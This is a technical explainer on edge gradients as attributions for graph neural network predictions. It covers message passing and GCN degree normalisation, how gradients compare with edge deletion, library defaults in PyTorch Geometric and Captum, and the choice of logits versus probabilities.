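# Edge gradients as explanations of graph neural network predictions: what their sign and size mean

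## What does it mean to explain a graph neural network's prediction by its edges?

A graph neural network (GNN) takes a graph as its input, which is a set of nodes and the edges that join them. In a molecule, the nodes are atoms and the edges are bonds. In a citation network, the nodes are papers, and an edge joins two papers when one cites the other. A GNN might predict whether the molecule is toxic or which field a paper belongs to. Its output doesn't include reasons for the prediction, so researchers have developed many methods for explaining predictions afterwards. Many of these methods give each edge a score for how much it matters to one prediction. One way to get the scores that takes little compute is to differentiate the model's output with respect to the strength of each edge. The result is a signed number called the edge gradient. People commonly read its size as the strength of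 the edge's influence on the prediction and its sign as the direction of that influence.

### Graphs, messages and layers

A GNN receives a graph $G=(V,E)$, with nodes $V$ and edges $E$, as two matrices. The feature matrix $X$ has one row per node, containing the numbers that describe that node. The adjacency matrix $A$ has a row and a column for every node, with a 1 where an edge joins two nodes and a 0 elsewhere. *Measuring What Matters* (Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues, 2026) calls this the dual nature of graph data. Cora, a citation network used in many GNN papers, has 2,708 documents as nodes, 5,429 citation links as edges, and 1,433 features per document that record its words. Most models treat an undirected edge as two directed ones, so an attribution method can score each direction separately.

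A GNN computes in layers. Each node's vector starts as its row of $X$, and each layer computes a new one from the node's current vector and those of its neighbours. The information sent along an edge in one layer is called a message. *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry* (Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues, 2017) showed that at least eight earlier models fit this scheme. Nearly all GNNs in use are now described as "message passing" models. They differ in how they compute messages, combine the messages that arrive at a node, and use the result to update the node's vector.

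The simplest version adds the messages up. In the form that He, Rafiey and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients*, analyse, with the edge weights written out, one sum-aggregation layer is

$$h_v^{(\ell)} = \varphi\Big(\sum_{u\in\mathcal N(v)} \omega_{uv}\, W^{(\ell)} h_u^{(\ell-1)}\Big).$$

Here $h_v^{(\ell)}$ is the vector of node $v$ after layer $\ell$, $\mathcal N(v)$ is the set of its neighbours, and $W^{(\ell)}$ is a matrix fixed by training and shared by all edges. The function $\varphi$ is usually nonlinear. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative entries with zero. The edge weight $\omega_{uv}$ multiplies the message from $u$ to $v$. In an unweighted graph it is 1 if the edge is present and 0 if it is absent, so including it doesn't change the prediction, but it lets us treat the presence of an edge as a quantity we can vary.

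The graph convolutional network (GCN), which Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, introduced, is the architecture on which most explanation methods get their first test. Its layer is

$$H^{(\ell)} = \sigma\big(\tilde D^{-1/2}\tilde A\,\tilde D^{-1/2} H^{(\ell-1)} W^{(\ell)}\big),\qquad \tilde A = A + I.$$

$H^{(\ell)}$ stacks the vectors of all nodes as rows, with $H^{(0)}=X$, and $\sigma$ is again a nonlinear function. Adding the identity matrix $I$ gives every node an edge to itself, so that its own vector is among those it combines. $\tilde D$ is the diagonal matrix of degrees, where the degree $\tilde d_v$ of a node is the number of its edges, the self-loop included. For a single node the rule reads

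$$h_v^{(\ell)} = \sigma\Big(\sum_{u\in\mathcal N(v)\cup\{v\}} \frac{1}{\sqrt{\tilde d_u \tilde d_v}}\; h_u^{(\ell-1)} W^{(\ell)}\Big).$$

The fraction is the degree normalisation. It multiplies a message between two nodes of degree 2 by 1/2, and a message between two nodes of degree 100 by 1/100. Removing one edge at $v$ therefore lowers $\tilde d_v$ and strengthens all the other messages into $v$, which matters for everything that follows.

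### From node vectors to a prediction

In node classification, the last layer gives each node one raw score, called a logit, per class. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities. The probability of class $c$ is $p_c = e^{z_c}/\sum_k e^{z_k}$, where $z_k$ is the logit of class $k$. With only two classes, a single logit $z$ is enough, and the sigmoid $1/(1+e^{-z})$ gives the probability of the positive class. In graph classification, the model makes one prediction for the whole graph, so a readout function first merges all node vectors into one. Pope, Kolouri and colleagues, in *Explainability Methods for Graph Convolutional Neural Networks*, averaged the vectors of a molecule's atoms to predict properties such as whether the molecule crosses the blood-brain barrier.

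Anyone who explains a prediction has to choose between explaining the logit and explaining the probability. A class's probability depends on every logit, so an edge can raise the probability of "toxic" without changing the logit for "toxic", by lowering the logit for "harmless". When Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) generated images typical of a class in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, they used logits because an optimiser could raise the probability by lowering the other classes' logits.

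In a graph neural network with $L$ layers, the prediction for a target node depends only on nodes at most $L$ steps away. These nodes, and the edges along which their messages can reach the target within $L$ layers, form the target's computation graph. *GNNExplainer* (Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2019) builds on the observation that the computation graph and its node features fully determine the model's prediction at that node.

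*Interpreting nodes and edges with saliency maps in GCN*, a tutorial for the GNN library StellarGraph, trains a two-layer GCN on Cora and picks one paper as the target. The model assigns this paper its class with probability 0.57. The paper's computation graph has 202 of Cora's 2,708 nodes and 210 directed edges, including self-loops. Every other edge in Cora gets a score of zero. He and colleagues draw the computation graph layer by layer, with a separate copy of an edge for each layer in which it can carry a message towards the target. An edge next to the target can therefore influence the output by several routes.

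### Explaining one prediction of a trained model

The explanations here are post hoc, meaning that the explainer works on a trained model whose parameters stay fixed. The alternative is to build a model whose structure is readable from the start. Post hoc explanations of the kind discussed here are also specific to one prediction. *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2020) calls such explanations instance-level and contrasts them with model-level ones, which describe the patterns that drive a model towards a class in general. Ying and colleagues insisted on explaining single predictions because the same edge can be essential for labelling one node and irrelevant for labelling another, so a single score for that edge cannot be right for every target.

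An attribution assigns each part of the input a number meant to measure how much that part matters for the prediction. An edge attribution is a function $E\to\mathbb R$, which gives one real number per edge. Many papers then keep only the highest-scoring edges and present the resulting subgraph as the explanation.

Scores for nodes alone would not show which connections a prediction depends on. Suppose a one-layer sum model with $W=1$ and no nonlinearity classifies a target node $v$, which has incoming edges from three other nodes $a$, $b$ and $c$ with the single features 3, 1 and −2. The logit is $3+1-2=2$, so the model predicts the positive class. Removing the edge from $a$ lowers the logit to $1-2=-1$ and flips the prediction, although the feature matrix is unchanged.

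Baldassarre and Azizpour (2019) compare graphs with images in *Explainability Techniques for Graph Convolutional Networks*. An image is also a graph, with pixels as nodes, but its edges always form the same regular grid, and a heat map over pixels covers them implicitly. When the connections vary from graph to graph, the presence of an edge is itself information. Edges are the only information in some tasks, such as BA-Shapes, a synthetic dataset from Ying and colleagues. It has 80 five-node "houses" attached to a random graph of 300 nodes, and the model has to predict whether a node is in the top, middle or bottom of a house or outside all of them. The nodes have no features, so only the edges can explain a prediction.

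### Two ways to score an edge

The most direct way to find out how much an edge matters is to take it away and run the model again. Write $\Phi(v;G)$ for the chosen output at node $v$, for example the logit of the predicted class. The deletion effect of the edge $(i,j)$, which He and colleagues, like many others, call occlusion, is

$$\mathrm{Occ}_v(i,j) = \Phi(v;G) - \Phi\big(v;G\setminus(i,j)\big),$$

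the output with the edge minus the output without it. A positive value means that the edge raises the output. In the example above the edges from $a$, $b$ and $c$ have deletion effects of 3, 1 and −2, so the first two are positive evidence for the class and the third is negative evidence.

The other approach leaves the edge in place and considers a tiny change in its weight. The edge gradient is

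$$\mathrm{Grad}_v(i,j) = \frac{\partial}{\partial \omega_{ij}}\Phi(v;G),$$

taken at the graph as it is, so at $\omega_{ij}=1$ for an unweighted graph. In the example the logit is $3\omega_{av}+\omega_{bv}-2\omega_{cv}$, and the gradients are again 3, 1 and −2.

The deletion effect and the edge gradient can both be read from the curve $f(\omega)$, the model's output as a function of one edge's weight with all other edges held fixed. In a sum-aggregation model, setting the weight to 0 is the same as deleting the edge, so the deletion effect is $f(1)-f(0)$, the slope of the straight line between the curve's two ends. The edge gradient is $f'(1)$, the slope of the curve at $\omega=1$. The two are equal if $f$ is a straight line but can differ otherwise. In the example, they agree for the logit but not for the probability. The probability of the positive class is 0.88 with all three edges and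 0.27 without the edge from $a$, so the deletion effect is 0.61. The gradient of the probability at the intact graph is $3\times 0.88\times 0.12$, or about 0.31, which has the same sign as the deletion effect but is about half as large.

"Without the edge" can mean two things. Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?*, distinguish two operations that are both called deletion. One removes the edge from the graph and recomputes everything that depends on the graph's structure, including degrees. The other keeps the structure and sets the message on the edge to zero. They prove that the two operations always give the same output for sum aggregation with fixed coefficients. With normalisation, the outputs can differ. Suppose the model in the example divides the sum by the number of neighbours, so that its output is $2/3$. Removing the edge from $a$ leaves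 two neighbours and an output of $-1/2$, for an effect of 1.17. Setting the message to zero leaves the divisor at 3 and gives an output of $-1/3$, for an effect of 1. The effects differ only because the remaining messages are divided by 2 in the first case and by 3 in the second. He and colleagues' formula describes the first operation, since the model runs on a graph that no longer contains the edge.

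Di Mauro and colleagues stress that neither operation is correct in general. A chemist who wonders what a molecule would do without a certain bond presumably wants the degrees recomputed, but someone who wants to know what one message contributed inside the network does not.

The deletion effect answers the question directly, so the main reason to use gradients is that they take less computation. Deletion requires one run of the model for every edge, whereas a single backward pass gives the gradients for all edges. *Edge-Level Explanations for Graph Neural Networks* (Kasanishi, Wang and Yamasaki, 2021) reports that removing edges one by one took an average of 3.6 seconds on Cora and 705 seconds on a larger graph of Amazon products.

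### From image saliency to edge gradients

Both scores come from work on image classifiers in 2013. Simonyan and colleagues started from a linear model, in which the score of a class is $w^{T}I+b$ for an image $I$ and the size of each weight in $w$ shows how much the corresponding pixel matters. A linear function approximates a deep network near a given image, and the function's weights are the derivatives of the class score with respect to the pixels. Simonyan and colleagues displayed the absolute values of these derivatives as a "saliency map", which discards the sign. Zeiler and Fergus, in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), covered portions of an image and recorded how the classifier's output changed. This method is called "occlusion", and the term is also used for edges, although they are not literally covered.

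Three papers applied gradient explanations to graphs in 2019, but they differed in what they scored. Pope and colleagues scored only nodes. They differentiated the class score with respect to each node's features, set negative derivatives to zero, and took the norm of the result. Baldassarre and Azizpour used the squared norm of the gradient, which also has no sign, and applied it to both node and edge features. In their toy problem, a disease spreads along edges, and each edge has a feature that marks the contact as virtual or real, so the edge can be scored through that feature. They noted that the approach fails when edges have no features or all have the same ones, because no gradient then reaches the connections.

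Only Ying and colleagues differentiated with respect to the adjacency matrix, and so scored the edges directly. They did this for GRAD, a baseline for their own method, GNNExplainer, which learns a mask over the edges. They expected GRAD to do poorly because, they argued, gradients on inputs that are either 0 or 1 can be very large over very small intervals. GRAD also differs from the edge gradient defined above because it uses the derivative of the model's loss. If the loss is the usual $-\log p_c$ for the predicted class, its derivative with respect to an edge weight $\omega$ is $-\frac{1}{p_c}\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial \omega}$, which is negative for an edge that supports the prediction. Comparing signs between papers therefore requires checking which quantity each one differentiated.

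In 2021, Kasanishi and colleagues sought to extend saliency maps to edges, noting that the method of Pope and colleagues explains only nodes. They treated an edge as a path for node information and scored it by the derivatives of the output with respect to the messages that its two endpoints send. In their model, a node sends the same message to all its neighbours. An edge's score is therefore the sum of one term for each endpoint, and two edges that share a node have one of those terms in common. Differentiating with respect to $\omega_{ij}$ avoids this, since each edge has its own weight.

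## How is the gradient for an edge computed?

Differentiating with respect to an edge requires treating every entry of the adjacency matrix as a weight that can take any real value, not only 0 or 1 (a continuous relaxation). The trained model needs no changes, because its layers can multiply a message by 0.9 as well as by 1. A weight of 0.9 may have no real-world meaning, for example when edges represent chemical bonds, but the derivative at 1 depends only on the model's output at weights arbitrarily close to 1.

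For one prediction, the computation has four steps:

1. Give every edge the weight 1 and run the model forward, keeping the node vectors of every layer.
2. Choose a single number from the output, such as the logit of the predicted class at the target node.
3. Backpropagate from that number, which means applying the chain rule layer by layer from the output towards the input. Training uses the same algorithm to adjust the model's parameters, but here the parameters stay fixed.
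4. Read off the derivative with respect to each edge weight.

Step 2 can use a number other than a class score. In *Explaining Graph Neural Networks for Node Similarity on Graphs*, Daza, Chu and colleagues (2024) differentiate the cosine similarity between the final vectors of two nodes, to find the edges that make the model treat the nodes as alike. The quantity differentiated must be a single number, and a different choice requires another backward pass.

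### A model with three neighbours

Take the one-layer sum model from the previous section again, but let the target's neighbours $a$, $b$ and $c$ have the features 2, −1 and 0. The logit is now

$$z = 2\,\omega_{av} - 1\,\omega_{bv} + 0\,\omega_{cv},$$

which is 1 when all the weights are 1. The edge gradients are the coefficients 2, −1 and 0, and the deletion effects are the same because the logit is linear in the weights.

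The gradient of each edge is the message that the edge carries. The score that Kasanishi and colleagues use differs because it adds up the derivatives with respect to the messages without multiplying them by the messages. Their formula would give all three edges a score of 1, since raising any message by one unit raises the logit by one unit.

### The formula for one layer

With more layers, the same edge carries a different message in each layer, so it helps to give each layer its own copy $\omega^{(\ell)}_{uv}$ of the weight. Write

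$$a_v^{(\ell)} = \sum_{u\in\mathcal N(v)} \omega_{uv}^{(\ell)}\, W^{(\ell)} h_u^{(\ell-1)}$$

for the sum of the messages that reach node $v$ in layer $\ell$, before the nonlinearity $\varphi$ acts on it. The weight $\omega_{uv}^{(\ell)}$ can influence the output $\Phi$ only through this sum, and the derivative of the sum with respect to the weight is the message $W^{(\ell)}h_u^{(\ell-1)}$. Let $g_v^{(\ell)} = \partial\Phi/\partial a_v^{(\ell)}$ be the sensitivity of the output to the receiving node, a vector with one entry for each entry of $a_v^{(\ell)}$. The chain rule then gives the layerwise edge gradient:

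$$\frac{\partial \Phi}{\partial \omega_{uv}^{(\ell)}} = \big(g_v^{(\ell)}\big)^{T}\, W^{(\ell)}\, h_u^{(\ell-1)}.$$

The gradient for an edge is the dot product of the sensitivity and the message. It is large when the message is large in the entries the output is sensitive to, and zero if either vector is zero or the two are at right angles.

The forward pass provides $h_u^{(\ell-1)}$, and the backward pass provides $g_v^{(\ell)}$. If the last layer has no nonlinearity and the chosen output is the logit of class $c$ at the target, $g^{(L)}$ has a 1 in entry $c$ at the target and is zero at every other node. The sensitivities one layer down follow from

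$$g_u^{(\ell-1)} = \varphi'\big(a_u^{(\ell-1)}\big)\odot \sum_{v:\,u\in\mathcal N(v)} \omega_{uv}^{(\ell)}\, \big(W^{(\ell)}\big)^{T} g_v^{(\ell)},$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Each node therefore collects sensitivities from the nodes to which it sends messages, so the backward pass uses the same edges as the forward pass in the opposite direction. With ReLU, $\varphi'$ is 0 wherever the incoming sum is negative. If that holds for every entry at a node, all the edges into the node have a layerwise gradient of 0 in that layer.

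He and colleagues write the formula using derivatives of one node's vector with respect to another's. They note that it doesn't require the network to be linear, although most of the results they prove with it do.

### From layerwise gradients to one number per edge

An ordinary GNN has one weight per edge, and every layer uses it. Changing $\omega_{uv}$ therefore changes all $L$ copies at once, and by the chain rule their effects add up:

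$$\frac{\partial \Phi}{\partial \omega_{uv}} = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \frac{\partial \Phi}{\partial \omega_{uv}^{(\ell)}}.$$

A graph with two nodes can be used to check that the layerwise gradients add up to the ordinary gradient. Suppose $u$ and $v$ have the features 3 and 1, an undirected edge joins them, and each node has a self-loop with a fixed weight of 1. The model has two linear sum layers with $W=1$, and the target is $v$. After the first layer both nodes have the value $3+1=4$, and after the second layer $v$ has the value 8. In the first layer, the direction $u\to v$ carries the message 3 to $v$, whose value reaches the output once, through the self-loop, so the layerwise gradient is 3. In the second layer the message is 4 and is added directly to the output, so the gradient is 4. The ordinary gradient for $u\to v$ should therefore be $3+4=7$. The output as a function of the edge weights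 is $1+6\omega_{uv}+\omega_{uv}\omega_{vu}$, and its derivative with respect to $\omega_{uv}$ is $6+\omega_{vu}$, which equals 7 when $\omega_{vu}=1$.

PyTorch Geometric, the GNN library that He and colleagues used for their experiments, attaches a mask with one number per edge to the model. A helper function in Debian's copy of the library's *utils.py* gives every layer the same mask, so backpropagation automatically sums the layers' contributions to each edge's gradient. To get the gradient for each layer separately, each layer needs its own mask, but one backward pass is still enough.

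### Before or after degree normalisation

The derivation above assumes plain sums of messages. A GCN also multiplies each message by $1/\sqrt{\tilde d_u\tilde d_v}$, where the degrees are sums of adjacency entries, so the gradient depends on whether the weight $\omega_{uv}$ counts towards the degrees.

PyTorch Geometric lets users do either. In its *Source code for torch_geometric.nn.conv.gcn_conv*, the GCN layer computes the normalisation before it sends messages. Its *Source code for torch_geometric.nn.conv.message_passing* multiplies each finished message by the edge mask just before adding the messages up, so the mask doesn't change the degrees used in the normalisation. The GCN layer also accepts an optional `edge_weight` argument, whose values enter before normalisation. The layer computes a node's degree as the sum of its incoming weights, so the gradient with respect to `edge_weight`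 includes the change in the degrees.

For a weight that enters before normalisation, the derivative of the sum at the receiving node is

$$\frac{\partial a_v}{\partial \omega_{uv}} = \frac{W h_u}{\sqrt{\tilde d_u \tilde d_v}} - \frac{a_v}{2\tilde d_v}.$$

An edge mask gives only the first term. The second term arises because increasing the weight of an edge into $v$ raises $\tilde d_v$, which shrinks every message arriving at $v$.

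The three-neighbour example shows the difference if a one-layer GCN replaces the sum model. Here the edges are undirected, the target $v$ has feature 0, and $a$, $b$ and $c$ have no other neighbours. With self-loops, $v$ has degree 4 and the others have degree 2, so the logit is $1/\sqrt 8$, or 0.35.

| Edge between $v$ and | Weight after normalisation, into $v$ | Weight before normalisation, into $v$ | Weight before normalisation, out of $v$ |
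|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ (feature 2) | 0.71 | 0.66 | −0.18 |
| $b$ (feature −1) | −0.35 | −0.40 | 0.09 |
| $c$ (feature 0) | 0 | −0.04 | 0 |

The edge from $c$ carries an empty message, yet it gets a negative gradient when the weight enters before normalisation, so where the weight enters can affect the gradient's sign as well as its size. The edge in the last column runs out of $v$ and can't carry a message to $v$ in a one-layer model, but it raises the degree of $a$ and so weakens the message that $a$ sends to $v$. For the same reason, an edge from a distant node into $a$ would get a non-zero gradient, even though no message could travel along it to $v$ within one layer.

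Both versions are valid, and they match the two meanings of deletion that Di Mauro and colleagues distinguish. A weight applied after normalisation corresponds to silencing one message, and a weight applied before normalisation corresponds to removing the edge and recomputing the degrees. Daza and colleagues define their explanation as the gradient with respect to the original adjacency matrix, so their formula includes the degrees. A third version is possible when the matrix is normalised before the model receives it, as in StellarGraph's tutorial. A plain gradient with respect to the entries of that matrix leaves out the factor $1/\sqrt{\tilde d_u\tilde d_v}$. In the example, this gradient would again be 2, −1 and 0. When the neighbours have very different degrees, leaving out the factor can change which edge ranks first, because a GCN scales down messages from well-connected nodes.

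### Two directions, self-loops and absent edges

An undirected edge has two directed gradients, which He and colleagues keep separate. The natural way to get a single score is to add them, because the sum is the derivative with respect to one weight shared by both directions. In the two-node example, the directions have gradients of 7 and 1. With a shared weight $\omega$, the output is $1+6\omega+\omega^2$, whose derivative at $\omega=1$ is 8. Averaging the gradients instead halves every score without changing the signs or the ranking. Showing only one direction is riskier, because a viewer can't tell what the other contributes. StellarGraph's tutorial does this by drawing each edge once and colouring it by one of its two entries in the matrix.

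Libraries also treat self-loops differently. When a PyTorch Geometric layer adds its own self-loops, the library extends the edge mask with entries fixed at 1 to cover them. These entries get no gradient, so no edge's score includes what a node passes to itself. In StellarGraph's tutorial, self-loops are ordinary entries of the adjacency matrix and get scores too. Comparing the sum of the edge scores with the logit therefore requires knowing whether the sum includes self-loops.

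The formula also applies to edges that don't exist. If a node $d$ with feature 5 has no edge to $v$ in the three-neighbour sum model, the derivative with respect to the missing weight, at $\omega_{dv}=0$, is 5. This estimates the effect of adding the edge. Whether software provides these derivatives depends on how it stores the graph. StellarGraph's tutorial needs the full adjacency matrix, which for Cora has 2,708 × 2,708 entries (about 7.3 million) for only 5,429 links. PyTorch Geometric normally works from a list of existing edges, and its mask in Debian's copy of *captum.py* has one entry per listed edge, so absent edges get no score. A user could add a candidate edge to the list with a mask value of 0, but a GCN would then count it in the degrees and change the prediction. Supplying 0 as its `edge_weight` avoids this. Daza and colleagues score only the non-zero entries of the adjacency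 matrix, which is the usual practice for explaining a prediction from the edges that the model used.

### Defaults that change the numbers

PyTorch Geometric can pass its masks to Captum, a library of attribution methods. Captum's plain gradient method, Saliency, returns absolute values by default. Unless the user sets the option `abs` to false, the result for the three-neighbour example is 2, 1 and 0, which doesn't show that the second edge counts against the prediction.

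Captum also restricts the choice of output. According to PyTorch Geometric's *Source code for torch_geometric.explain.algorithm.captum_explainer*, a binary classifier has to return probabilities, so the explainer differentiates the probability instead of the logit. In the example, the probability of the positive class is 0.73, so each gradient is multiplied by $0.73\times0.27$, which gives 0.39, −0.20 and 0. This factor is the same for every edge in a prediction, so it doesn't change their order. It varies between predictions and is close to zero when the model is confident.

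For ordinary graphs, *captum.py* switches off a step that passes the mask through a sigmoid, but the code for heterogeneous graphs, which have several types of nodes and edges, leaves it on by default. A mask value of 1 then becomes 0.73 before it multiplies the message, so the software computes the gradient for a graph with weakened edges and multiplies it by the sigmoid's slope, about 0.20.

### When no gradient reaches an edge

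Baldassarre and Azizpour noted that no gradient reaches edges without features. This happens because of how programs store graphs. PyTorch Geometric stores edges as a list of integers, which the program uses to determine which node's vector to fetch and where to send it. The program can compute a gradient for the fetched vector but not for the integers, because a node number can't change by a small amount. Giving each edge a weight solves the problem.

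When all edges have the same features, a derivative can exist, but it describes how the output responds to a change in the feature rather than to the presence of the edge. Baldassarre and Azizpour proposed collecting edge importance from the intermediate message-passing steps instead. The layerwise formula is similar, since it needs only the message and the sensitivity of the node that receives it.

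Some aggregation functions block the gradient even when every edge has a weight. Sums and means pass it to all neighbours, but max pooling keeps only the largest value in each entry of the incoming messages. If the three-neighbour model took the maximum, its output would be $\max(2,-1,0)=2$, and the edge gradients would be 2, 0 and 0. When messages are vectors, different neighbours can supply the maximum in different entries, but only one neighbour per entry gets any gradient, barring ties. Baldassarre and Azizpour give the example of a person with several sick neighbours. Any of them could explain the infection, but the explanation may include only one. They suggest searching for all the inputs that would give a similar prediction if the model had picked them as the maximum. This may well give a better explanation, but the result is no longer a derivative of the model.

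With max pooling, setting an edge's weight to 0 can also give a different result from removing the edge. If two neighbours send −1 and −3, the maximum is −1. Removing the first edge changes the maximum to −3, but setting its weight to 0 changes the maximum to 0, because the first neighbour's message becomes 0, which is greater than −3.

### What the computation costs

One backward pass gives the gradients for all the edges and takes a few times as long as a forward pass, however many edges there are. Deleting edges one at a time takes a forward pass for each edge. Edges outside the computation graph can be skipped, but that still leaves up to 210 forward passes for the paper whose prediction StellarGraph's tutorial explains.

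GNNExplainer optimises a new mask for each prediction, and every step takes a forward and a backward pass. *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network* (Luo, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) gives GNNExplainer's time complexity as $O(T|E|)$ for $T$ steps and $|E|$ edges. In experiments by He and colleagues, GNNExplainer ran for 100 steps on one of their synthetic tasks, so each explanation took about a hundred times as many passes as the edge gradient. Luo and colleagues' method, PGExplainer, trains a single network to explain many predictions. After that training, a new explanation takes $O(|E|)$ time, and they report that PGExplainer runs up to 108 times as fast as GNNExplainer. Integrated gradients fall between the edge gradient and GNNExplainer in number of passes. Captum's *Algorithm Comparison Matrix* lists one forward and one backward pass per step for each example, and StellarGraph's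 tutorial uses 50 steps.

Edge gradients require a separate backward pass for each target, so explaining the predictions for all of Cora's papers takes 2,708 backward passes. Computing them can also take more memory than an ordinary prediction. PyTorch Geometric can often compute and add up messages in one operation without storing them, but it turns this off when a mask is in place because the mask has to multiply each message separately. The program then stores one vector per edge in every layer until the backward pass has used it.

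## What does the size of an edge gradient measure?

The edge gradient is the rate at which the chosen output changes with the edge's weight, for small changes from its current value. If the gradient of a logit is 8, lowering the edge's weight from 1 to 0.99 lowers the logit by about 0.08. In the two-node model from the previous section, whose output is $1+6\omega+\omega^2$, this change lowers the output from 8 to 7.9201. Setting the weight to 0 lowers the output by 7 rather than 8, because the gradient shrinks as the weight decreases.

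People often treat the absolute value of an edge gradient as the edge's importance. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) do this in *Inference Attacks Against Graph Generative Diffusion Models* to protect the graphs on which a generative model trains. They differentiate a node classifier's loss with respect to every entry of the adjacency matrix and take absolute values. They then add or remove the edges with the smallest values, so that attackers learn less about the original graphs. Whether a small value means that an edge is unimportant depends on what contributes to that value.

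### Message and sensitivity

The layerwise gradient is the dot product of the message $W^{(\ell)}h_u^{(\ell-1)}$ and the sensitivity $g_v^{(\ell)}$ of the output to the receiving node, so its size is

$$\left|\frac{\partial \Phi}{\partial \omega_{uv}^{(\ell)}}\right| = \big\|g_v^{(\ell)}\big\|\;\big\|W^{(\ell)}h_u^{(\ell-1)}\big\|\;|\cos\theta|,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two vectors. If both are single numbers, a message of 10 with a sensitivity of 0.1 gives a gradient of 1, and so does a message of 0.1 with a sensitivity of 10. As He and colleagues point out, the sender's vector captures everything upstream of the edge in the computation graph, while the sensitivity captures every path from the receiving node to the output. The gradient alone doesn't show which of the two makes it large, but the forward and backward passes compute both vectors, so a user can look.

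The split between message and sensitivity is partly arbitrary, though. In a two-layer ReLU network without biases, multiplying $W^{(1)}$ by 10 and dividing $W^{(2)}$ by 10 leaves every prediction unchanged. The first layer's messages become ten times larger and the sensitivities to them ten times smaller. The edge gradients stay the same because they depend only on how the output varies with the edge weights.

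A gradient with respect to a node's features contains no such message term. In *Interpreting and Understanding Graph Convolutional Neural Network using Gradient-based Attribution Method*, Xie and Lu (2019) therefore multiply the gradient by the features to get the node's contribution. In a linear model $\sum_i w_i x_i$, the gradient is $w_i$ but the contribution of input $i$ is $w_i x_i$, and a first-order Taylor expansion extends this to nonlinear networks. For an edge in an unweighted graph, the input is 1, so multiplying the gradient by the input changes nothing.

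### Logits and probabilities

The unit of an edge gradient depends on which output is differentiated. For a two-class model with a single logit, the probability gradient is the logit gradient times $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the positive class (see the previous section).

| Logit | Probability | $p(1-p)$ | Probability gradient if the logit gradient is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
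| 1 | 0.731 | 0.197 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.045 | 0.09 |
| 6 | 0.9975 | 0.0025 | 0.005 |

A confident prediction therefore has a tiny probability gradient for every edge, even if it depends entirely on the edges. Suppose a model adds messages of 2 from each of three edges to get a logit of 6. Each edge has a probability gradient of 0.005, but removing all three lowers the probability from 0.9975 to 0.5.

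The gradient of the loss $-\log p$, where $p$ is the predicted probability of the true class, is the logit gradient multiplied by $1-p$, in absolute value. This factor is 0.0025 for a node that the model classifies correctly with a logit of 6, and 0.9975 for a node that it misclassifies with equal confidence. The same logit gradient therefore gives a score about 400 times larger at the misclassified node. Wang and colleagues use scores with this property, so edges around confidently and correctly classified nodes tend to look unimportant.

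### More than two classes

With several logits, switching from logits to probabilities can change the order of the edges as well as the scale. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, work out the derivative of the softmax. Applied to an edge weight, their result is

$$\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial \omega} = p_c\Big(\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial \omega} - \sum_k p_k \frac{\partial z_k}{\partial \omega}\Big).$$

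The bracket is the edge's effect on the logit of class $c$ minus its probability-weighted average effect on the logits of all classes. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) derives an equivalent relation for Grad-CAM, a method that produces heat maps for image classifiers.

Suppose a model gives three classes the probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Edge A raises all three logits at a rate of 2. Edge B raises the first logit at a rate of 1, lowers the second at the same rate and doesn't affect the third. For the first class, the logit gradients are 2 for A and 1 for B, but the probability gradients are 0 for A and 0.42 for B. Edge A has no effect on the probabilities because adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the softmax output.

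Lerma and Lucas conclude that two trained networks can give the same probabilities around an input but have very different logit gradients. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates this by adding the same term to all the logits of an image classifier. The change strongly distorted the heat maps based on logits but didn't affect the probabilities or the heat maps based on them. A two-class model with a single logit doesn't have this problem, since the probability determines the logit.

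One way around both problems is to differentiate the margin between the target class and the rest, which Di Mauro and colleagues use as one of their three outputs:

$$m_c = z_c - \log\sum_{k\neq c} e^{z_k} = \log\frac{p_c}{1-p_c}.$$

The gradient of the log-odds, $\log\frac{p_c}{1-p_c}$, is the probability gradient divided by $p_c(1-p_c)$, which gives 0 for edge A and 1.75 for edge B. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change this gradient, and it doesn't shrink just because the model is confident. Lerma and Lucas suggest log-probabilities as another option, but the gradient of $\log p_c$ is the probability gradient divided by $p_c$, so the edges keep the same order and the gradients still vanish as $p_c$ approaches 1.

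Researchers disagree about whether to use probabilities or logits, the outputs before the softmax. Lerma and Lucas generally favour probabilities, but they advise logits for methods that suffer from vanishing gradients, and the plain edge gradient is one. Xie and Lu use logits for the same reason. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found that gradient methods gave considerably different results for the two, and that they located the relevant parts of the input better with logits. That benchmark used images, so it's only indirect evidence about edges.

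### Which sizes can be compared

Within one prediction, all edge gradients have the same unit, so an edge with a gradient of 2 changes the output twice as fast as an edge with a gradient of 1.

Gradient sizes are harder to compare across predictions. If the logit is linear in an edge's weight, a logit gradient of 2 means that removing the edge lowers the logit by 2, whether it starts at 1 or 6. The prediction flips only if the logit starts at 1. Probability gradients differ between the two cases, but they also make every edge look negligible when the prediction is confident.

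Changing the unit, such as from logits to probabilities, can even reverse a conclusion drawn from averages over many graphs. Di Mauro and colleagues used fixed edge rankings from GNNExplainer and measured how far the output fell when they either removed the top edges from the graph or silenced the messages along them. For GCNs on one synthetic dataset, silencing messages had the larger average effect on the logit, but removing edges from the graph had the larger average effect on the probability. The experiment tested deletions rather than gradients, but averaging gradients raises the same problem.

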